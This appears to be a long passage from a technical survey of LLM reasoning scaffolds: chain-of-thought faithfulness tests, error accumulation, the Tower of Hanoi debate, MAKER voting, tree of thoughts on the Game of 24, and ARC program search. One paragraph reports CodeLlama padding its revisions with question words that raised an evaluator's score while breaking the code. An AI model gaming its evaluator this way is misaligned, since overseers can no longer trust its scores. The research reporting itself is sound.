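*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts a model's chain of thought short after each sentence in turn, adds words that force an immediate answer, and records when the model first becomes confident in its eventual answer. It calls later steps that contribute nothing "epiphenomenal". It uses only questions that the model gets wrong without a chain, to avoid counting a chain as useless just because the question was easy. But a sentence that comes after the answer has settled may still be a useful check. If the model goes back over a sum and finds no mistake, the answer stays the same, so the check appears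 to contribute nothing.

The other method is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) adds small random amounts to the numbers in one step, first with the earlier steps intact and then with those altered as well, because intact earlier steps may contain enough information to make up for the damaged one. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), corrupting one flagged type of step changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. But corrupting a neighbouring step or a random one lowered accuracy by only about two points, so most single steps in these chains were dispensable.

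Such results are easy to misread. In the octopus problem from earlier, the chain could be "7 × 5 = 35, 35 × 3 = 105, so the answer is 105". If an experimenter changes 35 to 36 and the model still answers 105, it may have ignored the working, or it may have copied the last line. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) argues that models reading a finished chain mainly follow the answer stated explicitly in the text. An experiment would then make the last step look important and the calculation unimportant, even if the model had needed the calculation to write that step.

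A model might also correct the planted error, which would make it look as if it ignored the chain. *CRoS* (2026) used these tests as training targets. Models rewarded for changing their answers when someone inserted mistakes explored and corrected themselves less. Models rewarded for changing their answers when someone cut the chain wrote less informative chains, many of which never derived the answer. Both groups scored as more dependent on their chains but reasoned worse.

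These experiments support the view that many sentences in a chain are redundant. They don't show that the model could have reached the answer without one, and Kurtulush's results on longer arithmetic problems suggest that it often couldn't.

### How errors add up

A longer chain also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. LeCun's calculation for tokens applies to steps too, under the same assumptions of a constant error rate and no recovery. If each step is right with probability p, all N steps are right with probability pᴺ. At 99.9% accuracy per step, all 1,000 steps of a chain are right 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time.

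| Accuracy per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | Length at which half succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost never | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 6,931 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from this formula than LeCun did. If each step is correct with probability p, a model succeeds half the time on tasks of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes that length about ten times greater. Raising accuracy per step from 99.9% to 99.99% would achieve this, but the improvement would barely show on a test of single steps.

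Neither of the formula's assumptions holds well. A constant error rate doesn't fit the multiplication results discussed in *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), where accuracy was 59% with three-digit numbers and 4% with four-digit ones. If the work grows with the number of digit pairs, from 9 to 16, a constant rate would predict about 39% for four-digit numbers. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models the error rate as rising with depth, by about a thousandth per step on its tasks. At that rate of increase, even a model with an initial error rate of zero would make a mistake within 37 steps about half the time.

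The other assumption is that a model never recovers from a mistake. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) had models carry out written arithmetic procedures and found that they almost never corrected a wrong first answer. Average accuracy was about 43 points lower with 95 steps than with 5.

Sinha and colleagues investigated why models make more mistakes at later steps. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words, then sent one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or recall of facts. When Qwen3-32B answered directly, it was almost perfect on the first word, but within 15 words it had made a mistake in more than half of the runs.

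Longer text was part of the cause. To test whether the mistakes themselves also mattered, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. The more totals were wrong, the worse the model did on later turns, even though they scored each turn only on whether the model updated the previous total correctly. The largest models they tested without reasoning, including DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after 100 turns of correct history but did worse when the history contained errors. These models may have been continuing the pattern of errors in the text.

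Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't have this problem, even when every previous total was wrong. Their chains of thought didn't refer to earlier answers. Deleting the old turns also helped the models that answered directly, so a program that controls the model's context can prevent some errors.

In a final test, Sinha and colleagues sent many words at once and looked for the longest list a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even the largest models couldn't get past six words. With one, DeepSeek-R1 handled over 100 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. GPT-5 made about one error per 10,000 steps, assuming its errors were independent and uncorrected. Majority voting over separate attempts helped little. The test measures reliability better than serial depth, since addition has parallel shortcuts. Newer models have since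 replaced all of those tested.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument over long chains of thought concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, largest at the bottom, and the player has to move the stack to another peg. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never place a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

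In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. They compared these with models without reasoning at equal token budgets, and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models without reasoning did as well or better on easy puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed completely on hard ones. DeepSeek-R1 solved Tower of Hanoi with eight disks 18% of the time, but never with nine. Near the point of failure, the reasoning models began writing shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models have a fundamental limit.

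Error accumulation would produce much of this collapse. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so if accuracy per move stays the same, it squares the chance of success. A model that solves eight disks half the time would solve nine 25% of the time, ten 6% and eleven 0.4%. R1's 18% on eight disks would become about 3% on nine, and with about 25 attempts per puzzle, no successes would be unsurprising.

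But a constant error rate doesn't fully explain the results, because it would make the first 50 moves equally reliable with ten disks and with twelve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. A constant error rate also doesn't explain the shorter chains.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the test. At about ten tokens per move, a full solution fills a 64,000-token limit at twelve or thirteen disks. Some models gave length as their reason for stopping, and one wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen conceded that most models failed well before they reached the limit, and suggested that they misjudged how much room they had. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the first mistake typically came around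 move 40 with eight disks and within the first 100 moves with ten. Their revised paper drops the puzzles with more than twelve disks, to which the output limit is a good objection. The limit is a poor explanation for illegal moves early in an eight-disk solution.

Lawsen's second objection was stronger. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues had included unsolvable puzzles, with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, and scored the models as failing them. They removed those cases too, but pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

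Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model solved River Crossing reliably with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The small puzzles were harder because very few sequences of crossings are legal. They test search better than the Tower of Hanoi, where a simple rule gives every move. The result also shows that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

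Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the output limit on the Tower of Hanoi by asking Gemini for a few moves at a time and starting each new prompt from the resulting position. Gemini still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks onwards. They mostly made legal moves but kept returning to earlier positions. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found a similar limit of seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 when they wrote the whole solution at once.

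Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Nearly all of the programs worked, though there were only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data and that using a tool is not reasoning. This is a fair point about understanding, since a model can reproduce a famous program from memory. But the models had access to a correct method in some form, and most of the failures with long move lists came from not carrying it out correctly.

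### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training.

In MAKER, each model call produces one move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The program makes at least three calls for every move and keeps sampling until one answer is three votes ahead. It then puts the winning move and position into the next prompt and discards the rest, so the model never has to find its place in a long solution or process its earlier mistakes.

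Voting works because it reduces errors much faster than it adds cost. Suppose a single call is right with probability p and, in the worst case, every wrong call gives the same wrong answer. The correct answer then gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With one error per 1,000 calls, roughly the measured rate, a single call per move would have no realistic chance of finishing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million moves, low enough to solve the whole puzzle 35% of the time. A lead of three cuts it to one in a billion and raises the success rate to 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. If each call had to produce several moves, the number of calls needed would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call, because whole sequences would have to match to count as votes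 for the same answer.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a few moves were harder than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of sampling. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Discarding them barely changed the overall error rate, because they were rare, but it reduced the number of moves on which two calls were both wrong.

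People supplied much of the solution. They chose the strategy, made each move a separate step, and specified how to describe a position so that the next call had everything it needed. A standard strategy for an even number of disks alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Given the previous move, almost nothing is left to decide, and a few lines of ordinary code could follow the same rule. Meyerson and colleagues say they were testing execution, not the ability to find a plan.

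The strategy may be the smaller part of that help, since models often suggest it when nobody provides one, and giving it to Shojaee and colleagues' models made no difference. Voting was possible because the task was split into single moves and a program kept track of the position. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to automate the splitting, using model calls to propose ways to divide a task and vote on them. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where the ways of splitting the problem are also well known. MAKER is strong evidence that a program can iterate reliably even when the model is unreliable at each step, provided someone has first found the right step to repeat.

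### When the votes agree on a wrong move

Voting also works only if the correct answer is the most common one. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of coloured pieces swap places along a line by sliding and jumping. Their prompts included the optimal strategy. With fifteen pieces a side, the solution takes only 255 moves, but GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting never completed it, even with voting.

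Nearly all of the model's moves were reliable, but on a few positions it gave a wrong answer more than half the time. These positions mostly differed from model to model. If a model is right 40% of the time and its other answers all agree, requiring a three-vote lead lowers its accuracy to 23%, and a larger lead lowers it further. GPT-5.2 with voting solved the longer sixteen-piece puzzle 96% of the time, so neither the length of the task nor its rules explain the failure with fifteen pieces.

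Pushkin and Abbé's remedy restores some of the context that MAKER removes. When the votes on a move disagree, their system asks the model to play out eight moves from the current position and from the one before it. The system discards any continuation that contradicts the moves already made, then counts what the rest propose for the disputed move. Writing several moves ahead lets the model revise a move that leads to trouble. With this change, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with fifteen pieces every time, and the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini with thirteen pieces rose from 0% to 76%. The correction comes from the model's own look-ahead, while the program still commits to one move at a time and never takes one back.

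## Tree search around a model

Unlike Pushkin and Abbé's program, a tree search keeps several unfinished solutions at once, so it can drop one and continue from another. In tree of thoughts, the search uses the language model's ratings to select which to drop.

### The algorithm

Yao and colleagues call one step of a solution a "thought". It can be a line of arithmetic, a word in a crossword or a plan for an essay. A thought has to be small enough that the model can propose several different ones, and large enough that the model can judge whether it helps. A state consists of the problem and the thoughts written so far. The proposer is a prompt for the model to suggest possible next thoughts, and the evaluator is a prompt for it to judge how promising a state looks.

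The breadth-first version works like this:

1. Start with the problem as the only state.
2. Call the proposer on every state in the current set, and make a new state from each suggestion.
3. Call the evaluator on every new state.
4. Keep the b best states and delete the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then output the best state.

The depth-first version follows the most promising thought until it reaches an answer or the evaluator's rating falls below a threshold. If the rating is too low, the program prunes the state, ignoring everything that could follow from it, and returns to the previous state to try the next suggestion. Only this version backtracks. The breadth-first version can recover from a bad choice only if a better state is among the b states it kept.

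Many later systems use Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It estimates the value of a step by completing solutions from there and averaging their scores. From a state s, it next tries the step a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · √(log N(s) / N(s, a)),

in the form given by Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reward Barrier*. Q is the average score of the step so far, N(s) counts visits to the state, and N(s, a) counts how often the program has tried that step there. The second term is large for steps that it has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how much this matters.

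Sharon distinguishes the evaluator from the goal test, which descriptions of tree of thoughts often conflate. The evaluator estimates whether an unfinished solution can still succeed, while the goal test checks whether a finished one is correct. In the Game of 24, the goal test is simple arithmetic, but the evaluator has to estimate whether three remaining numbers can still make 24.

### Working through 4, 9, 10 and 13

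For this game, Yao and colleagues used the breadth-first version with three rounds and kept five states per round. The evaluator rated each state "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program asked for three ratings of each. Part of a run on 4, 9, 10 and 13 might look like this:

| Round | Suggested step | Numbers left | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Maybe |
| 1 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | Impossible |
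| 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | Impossible |
| 2 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | Sure |
| 3 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | Solved |

The answer is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24. The program could also have reached 4 and 6 by subtracting 4 from 10 first. It would then store the same position twice, because it identifies a state by the steps that led to it. Classical search programs merge such duplicates, and Sharon suggests doing the same here where the program can work out the position from the text.

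The number of model calls depends on how many steps the proposer suggests. The proposer runs once in the first round and five times in each of the next two, for a total of 11 calls. If it lists eight steps each time, the evaluator rates 88 states three times each, which brings the total to 275 calls. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gets about the same number, from roughly 70 states at four calls each. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024), in *Planning with Language Models Through The Lens of Efficiency*, assume three suggestions and one rating per state and get 60. Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm of Thoughts*, give an average of 109.

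All this effort goes into a very small puzzle. Four numbers make six pairs, and each pair can combine in up to six ways, so there are at most 36 first steps. Each first step allows at most 18 second steps, and each of those allows at most 6 third steps. Katz and colleagues count 1 + 36 + 648 + 3,888 = 4,573 positions, which an ordinary computer can check almost instantly.

### Three comparisons with the tree's 74%

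Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 in May 2023 on 100 fairly hard games from a website that ranks 1,362 games by how long people take to solve them.

| Method | Games solved | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 7.3% | |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% | |
| Most common answer from 100 chains | 9.0% | |
| Up to 10 revisions, with the program reporting errors | 27% | |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% | $0.13 |
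| Best of 100 chains | 49% | $0.47 |
| Tree, keeping one state per round | 45% | |
| Tree, keeping five states per round | 74% | $0.74 |

In the well-known comparison, tree search succeeds 74% of the time and a single chain of thought 4%, but the tree uses a hundred or more model calls and the chain uses one. Taking the best of 100 chains raises the chain's result to 49%, which cuts the tree's lead from 70 points to 25. Tree search also costs 57% more than 100 chains, so the same money would buy about 157 chains.

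"Best of 100" counts a game as solved if any of the 100 chains is right. Finding that chain requires a checker, which is easy to write for this game because a program can do the arithmetic. Without a checker, taking the most common answer solves only 9% of the games. For a task with no reliable checker, 9% would be the fairer comparison for plain sampling, though the tree search would also have to work without a check on its final answers.

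The two methods generate similar numbers of tokens, 5,500 for the tree and 6,700 for the 100 chains. The paper lists only 1,400 prompt tokens for the tree, which would mean that the tree used fewer tokens of both kinds and still cost more. Sel and colleagues report 13,900 prompt tokens, which fits the price much better, so the 1,400 probably has a misplaced decimal point.

The results for single chains help explain the tree's remaining lead. If every chain had an independent 4% chance on every game, 100 chains would solve 98% of the games. They solved half, so on many games GPT-4 must have had almost no chance of finding the answer by sampling from the start. About 60% of the chains had failed after their first equation. Tree search prompts GPT-4 for a list of different first equations and rates them before continuing. The 45% result shows that this helps even when the program keeps only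 one state per round and has no other branch to fall back on.

The 74% has not proved very stable. *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts* (2025) cites a later experiment in which GPT-4 with the tree solved 41% of 100 randomly chosen games, which should be easier on average than the original hundred. Newer scaffolds have done better, and *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81% from a slimmer tree. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 100%, a score that leaves the game unable to distinguish good scaffolds from better ones. Its method works forwards from the four numbers and backwards from 24, and uses a function to match the two ends.

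### The same search in a single reply

Sel and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 needed an outside program to run the search. Their prompt contained five worked examples that recorded whole searches, including first steps that failed. GPT-4 then wrote its own search in one reply and solved 71% of the same 100 games, compared with the 69% they reported for the tree search. That difference is too small to be meaningful on 100 games, but the single reply used only about 1,000 generated tokens. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, whose examples show only the steps that lead to the solution, solved 4%.

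In 2023, GPT-4 could therefore try openings and abandon them in writing after seeing examples. It also visited fewer positions than the plain depth-first search that the examples imitated. With the same method, Claude 3 solved 68% and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 55%. Fine-tuning had a similar effect on the weaker GPT-3.5, which went from 3% to 63% after training on 900 recorded searches, but only to 12% after training on 900 ordinary chains of thought.

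The method has a size limit, because the record of a search has to fit in one reply. GPT-4 ran out of tokens on 9% of the games. In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues object that counting the reply as one call is misleading, because its length can grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. The evidence from a second puzzle, small crosswords, is also doubtful. Sel and colleagues report that their method got 52% of words correct, against 46.5% for tree of thoughts, but Yao and colleagues report 60% for tree of thoughts.

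Reasoning models write such searches without examples. In *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025), OpenAI's o1 solved 73% of an easier set of Game of 24 puzzles and 27% of a harder one. It calculated correctly but often wrongly concluded that no solution existed. Some other reasoning models got stuck in seemingly endless chains of reasoning. *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025) later reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 86% of easier puzzles and 65% of harder ones, while o3 solved 85% and 22%.

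These scores don't show whether a single chain had overtaken the tree by 2025, because the puzzles were different. The models tested are also well behind current ones. Writing out every position in a game would take about 46,000 tokens at ten tokens per position, so a careful reasoning model has room to solve any of these games by brute force.

### How good the evaluator has to be

On the Game of 24, the choice of model matters more for proposing steps than for evaluating them. When Yao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for both, tree search solved 19% of the games. Replacing only the evaluator with GPT-4 raised this to 31%, while replacing only the proposer raised it to 64%. A weak evaluator can do fairly well here because the search is only three steps deep and the last step is easy to judge.

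"Tree of Thoughts" also tested the method on crosswords, where the evaluator had a larger role. The program filled in a 5 × 5 grid word by word, depth first, and backtracked when GPT-4 judged that one of the remaining clues had no possible answer. It got 60% of the words right and completed 4 of 20 puzzles, while a chain of thought averaged 15.6% of the words and 1% of the puzzles. But the evaluator sometimes pruned correct grids because it failed to recognize a rare word, such as "agend", an old form of "agendum", which it treated as a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the program found full solutions to four puzzles, including three that the normal version had missed, but it selected only one of them as its final output.

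Without backtracking, the share of correct words fell to 20%. That version also stopped after 20 steps, while the full search could take 100, so the lack of backtracking may not explain the whole drop.

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate an evaluator has to be. They had CodeLlama-13B, an open model for programming, write database queries and, for GSM8K problems, short Python programs. They compared three uses of an evaluator. Re-ranking sampled five complete programs and picked the one with the highest score. Iterative correction revised a complete program for up to ten rounds. Monte Carlo tree search built the program line by line or clause by clause.

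To control the evaluator's accuracy, they simulated one that had access to the right answer. It gave the true score with a chosen probability and the reverse of that score otherwise. When this probability was 80% or less, tree search did worse than both simpler methods. At 90%, its results rose sharply and it began to beat them.

Tree search needs a more accurate evaluator than re-ranking does because it relies on more ratings. Re-ranking uses ratings once, on finished programs, while in a tree search one bad rating near the root can steer the search away from every correct solution. If the search has a 90% chance of keeping a correct branch at each step, it keeps that branch through three steps 73% of the time and through eight steps only 43% of the time. Keeping several branches reduces this risk but takes more computation.

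Chen and colleagues then tested real models as evaluators. They gave the models pairs of programs, one correct and one wrong, and recorded how often the correct one scored higher. Guessing would favor the correct program 50% of the time. Spider and Bird are sets of database questions.

| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| CodeLlama-13B, shown what each program outputs | 83.6% | 79.6% | 70.6% |
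| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, shown what each program outputs | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |

Running the programs helped CodeLlama more on the database questions than replacing it with GPT-4 Turbo did. In half of the errors the researchers inspected, CodeLlama had preferred a program that didn't run.

Even the improved evaluators were not accurate enough for tree search to beat re-ranking. With the best one on Spider, re-ranking answered 70.3% of the questions correctly and tree search 67.5%. With a perfect evaluator, re-ranking reached 71.0% and tree search 76.2%. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

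GPT-4 Turbo did pass 90% on GSM8K, but Chen and colleagues left it out of the full comparison because of its price. Current models are probably much better judges than any of these, so the finding that models are not accurate enough should become outdated sooner than the finding that tree search needs a more accurate evaluator than re-ranking does. The exact threshold is less certain because it comes from one small generator on three datasets.

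### Models checking their own work

The simplest evaluator is the model that wrote the solution. According to Chen and colleagues, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models may reject their own correct plans without outside feedback. They also noted that reported gains from self-correction may depend on outside help, such as using the known answer to decide when to stop revising. In Yao and colleagues' revision method, the program gave GPT-4 this kind of help by telling it when its equation was wrong, but GPT-4 still solved only 27% of the games.

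Chen and colleagues' experiments show that stopping at the wrong time can produce wrong answers. They examined 37 Spider questions that re-ranking got right and iterative correction got wrong. In 15 of them, the model wrote a correct query during its revisions, but the evaluator gave a later, wrong query a higher score.

On the mathematics problems, when told to fix its program, CodeLlama copied it out and added explanations in English. The explanations repeated words from the question, which raised the evaluator's score, but the result no longer ran. Accuracy fell from 39.4% on the first attempt to 10.2%. Checking that each program would run raised it to 42.2%. Chen and colleagues relate this to earlier work on self-correction, including a 2023 analysis by Stechly and colleagues.

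These results concern models without reasoning training. A reasoning model may well catch more of its own mistakes, but it still relies on the same knowledge to check an answer as it did to produce it.

### Code and external verifiers

In *Thought of Search*, Katz and colleagues judge these methods by two standards from classical search. An algorithm is sound if every solution it returns is valid, and complete if it is sure to find a solution when one exists. Tree of thoughts is neither, because the model may propose an illegal step and the program may delete the only branch that leads to a solution.

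Their alternative uses the model only before the search. They asked GPT-4 for two short Python functions, one that lists every position reachable in one step and one that checks whether a game is solved. A person checked the code and asked for corrections if needed. Over five trials, the first function took 1.2 requests on average and the second took one. An ordinary breadth-first search then solved all 1,361 solvable games and correctly reported that the remaining one had no solution. Searching all the games took between 2 and 7 seconds, about as long as a single call to GPT-4.

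This is a strong argument against using a hundred model calls per game on the Game of 24. It is weaker as an argument about search in general, because a complete search through 4,573 positions needs no judgement at all. A larger puzzle would need a good rule for choosing branches, which Katz and colleagues leave to future work. The method also requires a problem whose legal steps someone can write as code, and a person who can tell whether the code is right. (Later work has replaced most of that person's feedback with automatic tests.)

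In 2024, the planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed another division of labour, called LLM-Modulo. A language model generates a complete plan, and external programs check it. If the plan fails, the model uses their feedback to try again. If the checkers are sound, any plan the system accepts is valid.

Katz and colleagues reply that the proposal doesn't explain where sound checkers would come from when nobody has a formal model of the problem. The language model also isn't guaranteed to ever produce a valid plan, so the loop might run forever. Even with a maximum number of rounds, the method isn't guaranteed to find a plan when one exists. They also argue that if a program can tell which steps are valid, it may be able to generate those steps itself, without a language model.

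That last argument works for the Game of 24, but many useful checkers can't generate solutions. Tests can reject a faulty program without showing how to write a better one, and there are far too many possible programs to list. For such problems, it makes sense to have the model propose candidates and rely on the checker to catch errors, as LLM-Modulo does. The same reasoning applies equally to plain sampling, so it supports using external verifiers more than it supports tree search.

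### Trees and plain sampling on a budget

A fair test gives plain sampling as many tokens as the tree. *Deliberate Reasoning in Language Models as Structure-Aware Planning* (2024) lists the token use and accuracy of several methods on GSM8K with Llama-3-8B:

| Method | Tokens per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 170 | 76.9% |
| Vote over 32 chains | 5,200 | 87.3% |
| Tree of thoughts | 10,800 | 83.0% |
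| RAP, a Monte Carlo tree search | 18,600 | 86.2% |
| SWAP, the paper's own method | 12,400 | 92.6% |

Voting beat the two older tree methods with at most half as many tokens. SWAP beat voting, but it used more than twice as many tokens and a fine-tuned model. Without planning, the fine-tuned model scored 80.1% with 310 tokens, so the search itself improved the score considerably. A fair comparison would be between SWAP and voting over many answers from the same fine-tuned model.

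*Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) studied how two newer tree methods use a larger token budget. Each method received between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens per problem on GSM8K and on 500 harder mathematics problems, using Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

The first method, DPTS, is a Monte Carlo tree search. It has to complete many solutions before its estimates are informative, so it wastes a small token budget. With 3,000 tokens and the larger model, it failed to reach any answer on 74% of the harder problems. Raising the budget from the lowest to the highest level increased the smaller model's accuracy on these problems from 23.4% to 45.5%.

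The second, SSDP, merges branches whose texts look similar and permanently discards the unexplored steps of the one it removes. It reaches answers quickly but soon runs out of branches to explore. It used about 2,000 tokens on average whether it had 3,000 or 10,000 available. Mahila and colleagues call this failure to use a larger budget "inelasticity". On GSM8K with the smaller model, SSDP ran out of branches on nearly every problem and scored 23.7%.

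Even the larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored only 56.6% on GSM8K with SSDP. In Kurtulush's tests, the same model scored 73.6% with one chain of thought of at most 2,048 tokens. The prompts and scoring differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but there is little sign that exploring several branches helped.

Madahar (2025), in *Lateral Tree-of-Thoughts Surpasses ToT by Incorporating Logically-Consistent, Low-Utility Candidates*, gives two reasons why a larger budget may not help an ordinary tree. After a few suggestions, the model mostly repeats itself in slightly different words. And an early rating tends to undervalue a branch that pays off late. Madahar writes the rating as

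v = μ − λΔ + ε,

where μ is the branch's true value, Δ is the number of steps until it pays off, λ is the penalty for each step of delay and ε is random error. A good branch with a large Δ can therefore score below a mediocre one that looks nearly finished.

Madahar's remedy gives many low-rated but logically consistent branches a small trial budget and promotes any that improve quickly. The paper reports accuracy equal to or better than that of a chain of thought, an ordinary tree and Monte Carlo tree search at matched compute, on mathematics, programming and the Game of 24. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) instead orders the search using the probabilities the model assigns to its own steps. With a small fixed number of model calls, this method matched or beat the original breadth-first and depth-first methods on three tasks, including a block-stacking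 puzzle. Better search rules can therefore make a tree more efficient, but beating another tree is a weaker test than beating repeated sampling.

The repetition that Madahar describes also appears in creative writing. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) asked for eight responses to each prompt and counted how many were meaningfully different. At a medium level of randomness, separate chains of thought averaged 2.59 and tree branching averaged 2.27. Assigning each branch a personality and an audience raised the count to 4.57. The trees had only one level, so the test measures branching and not search.

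### Problems that suit a tree

Tree search is most likely to help on tasks where a program can reliably check final answers, such as mathematics with a known form of answer and code with tests. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion in their review, *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, and cite typical gains of 10–40% from Monte Carlo methods in these areas. The baseline for those gains, however, is a single answer made of the model's most likely tokens, which takes a small fraction of the compute. They call for a standard way to report compute because current studies are hard to compare.

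A checker helps repeated sampling as much as it helps tree search, so a tree has an advantage only when early mistakes are also common and can be detected before the end. The Game of 24 suits tree search better than many practical problems do, because most chains go wrong in their first equation and it is fairly easy to judge whether the three remaining numbers can still make 24. Many of its positions can also be discarded. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) tests a rule from classical planning that deletes a position unless it contains some new combination of facts, and finds that the rule could remove 88% of the game's positions on average.

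Search depth also affects whether backtracking helps. In Qin and colleagues' experiments with small models, backtracking did worse than independent attempts on Countdown but better on hard Sudoku, which requires deeper search. The proof about short and long chains suggests the same effect of depth.

Plain sampling is the better choice for short problems that the model often gets right. In Yao and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 86% with one chain to 90% with a tree. Revising a single draft can also be enough. When Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 write four paragraphs that each ended in a given sentence, tree search scored 7.56 out of 10 for coherence, and repeatedly revising one draft scored 7.67.

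One long chain has an advantage over sampling and ordinary trees because the model can see everything it has tried. In the Game of 24 tree, each call to the proposer contains only the numbers that remain, so nothing learned on a failed branch reaches the next one. A long chain is slow to generate, since each token has to wait for the one before. A tree can explore branches in parallel, but it has to wait for the evaluator, and at each level the faster branches wait for the slowest. Zhong and colleagues reduce the waiting by extending likely branches before their ratings arrive, which makes several tree methods 1.2 to 3 times faster.

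## Program search and refinement loops on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

On Chollet's ARC puzzles, a scaffold can test candidate programs on each puzzle's example pairs, so it doesn't have to rely on the model's own judgement as tree search usually does. The interpreter, rather than the model, also performs any iteration that the puzzle's rule requires.

### One cycle on a small puzzle

Most ARC grids have many rows, but a single row is enough to show the method. Let 0 stand for an empty cell, 1 for blue and 2 for red. The two examples are

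2 0 0 1 → 0 0 2 1

2 0 0 0 0 1 → 0 0 0 0 2 1

and the test input is 2 0 0 0 1 0 0.

Suppose the model first proposes a program that moves the red cell two places to the right. The scaffold runs it on both examples. It gets the first one right, but turns the second into 0 0 2 0 0 1. The scaffold then sends the model its program, the output it should have produced and the output it did produce, and asks for a revision. The model might reply with this:

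```
def solve(row):
    red = row.index(2)
    while row[red + 1] == 0:
        row[red], row[red + 1] = 0, 2
        red += 1
    return row
```

The new program moves red to the right while the next cell is empty. The loop runs twice on the first example and four times on the second, and could run 28 times on a row of 30 cells, without the model having to work out any of the moves.

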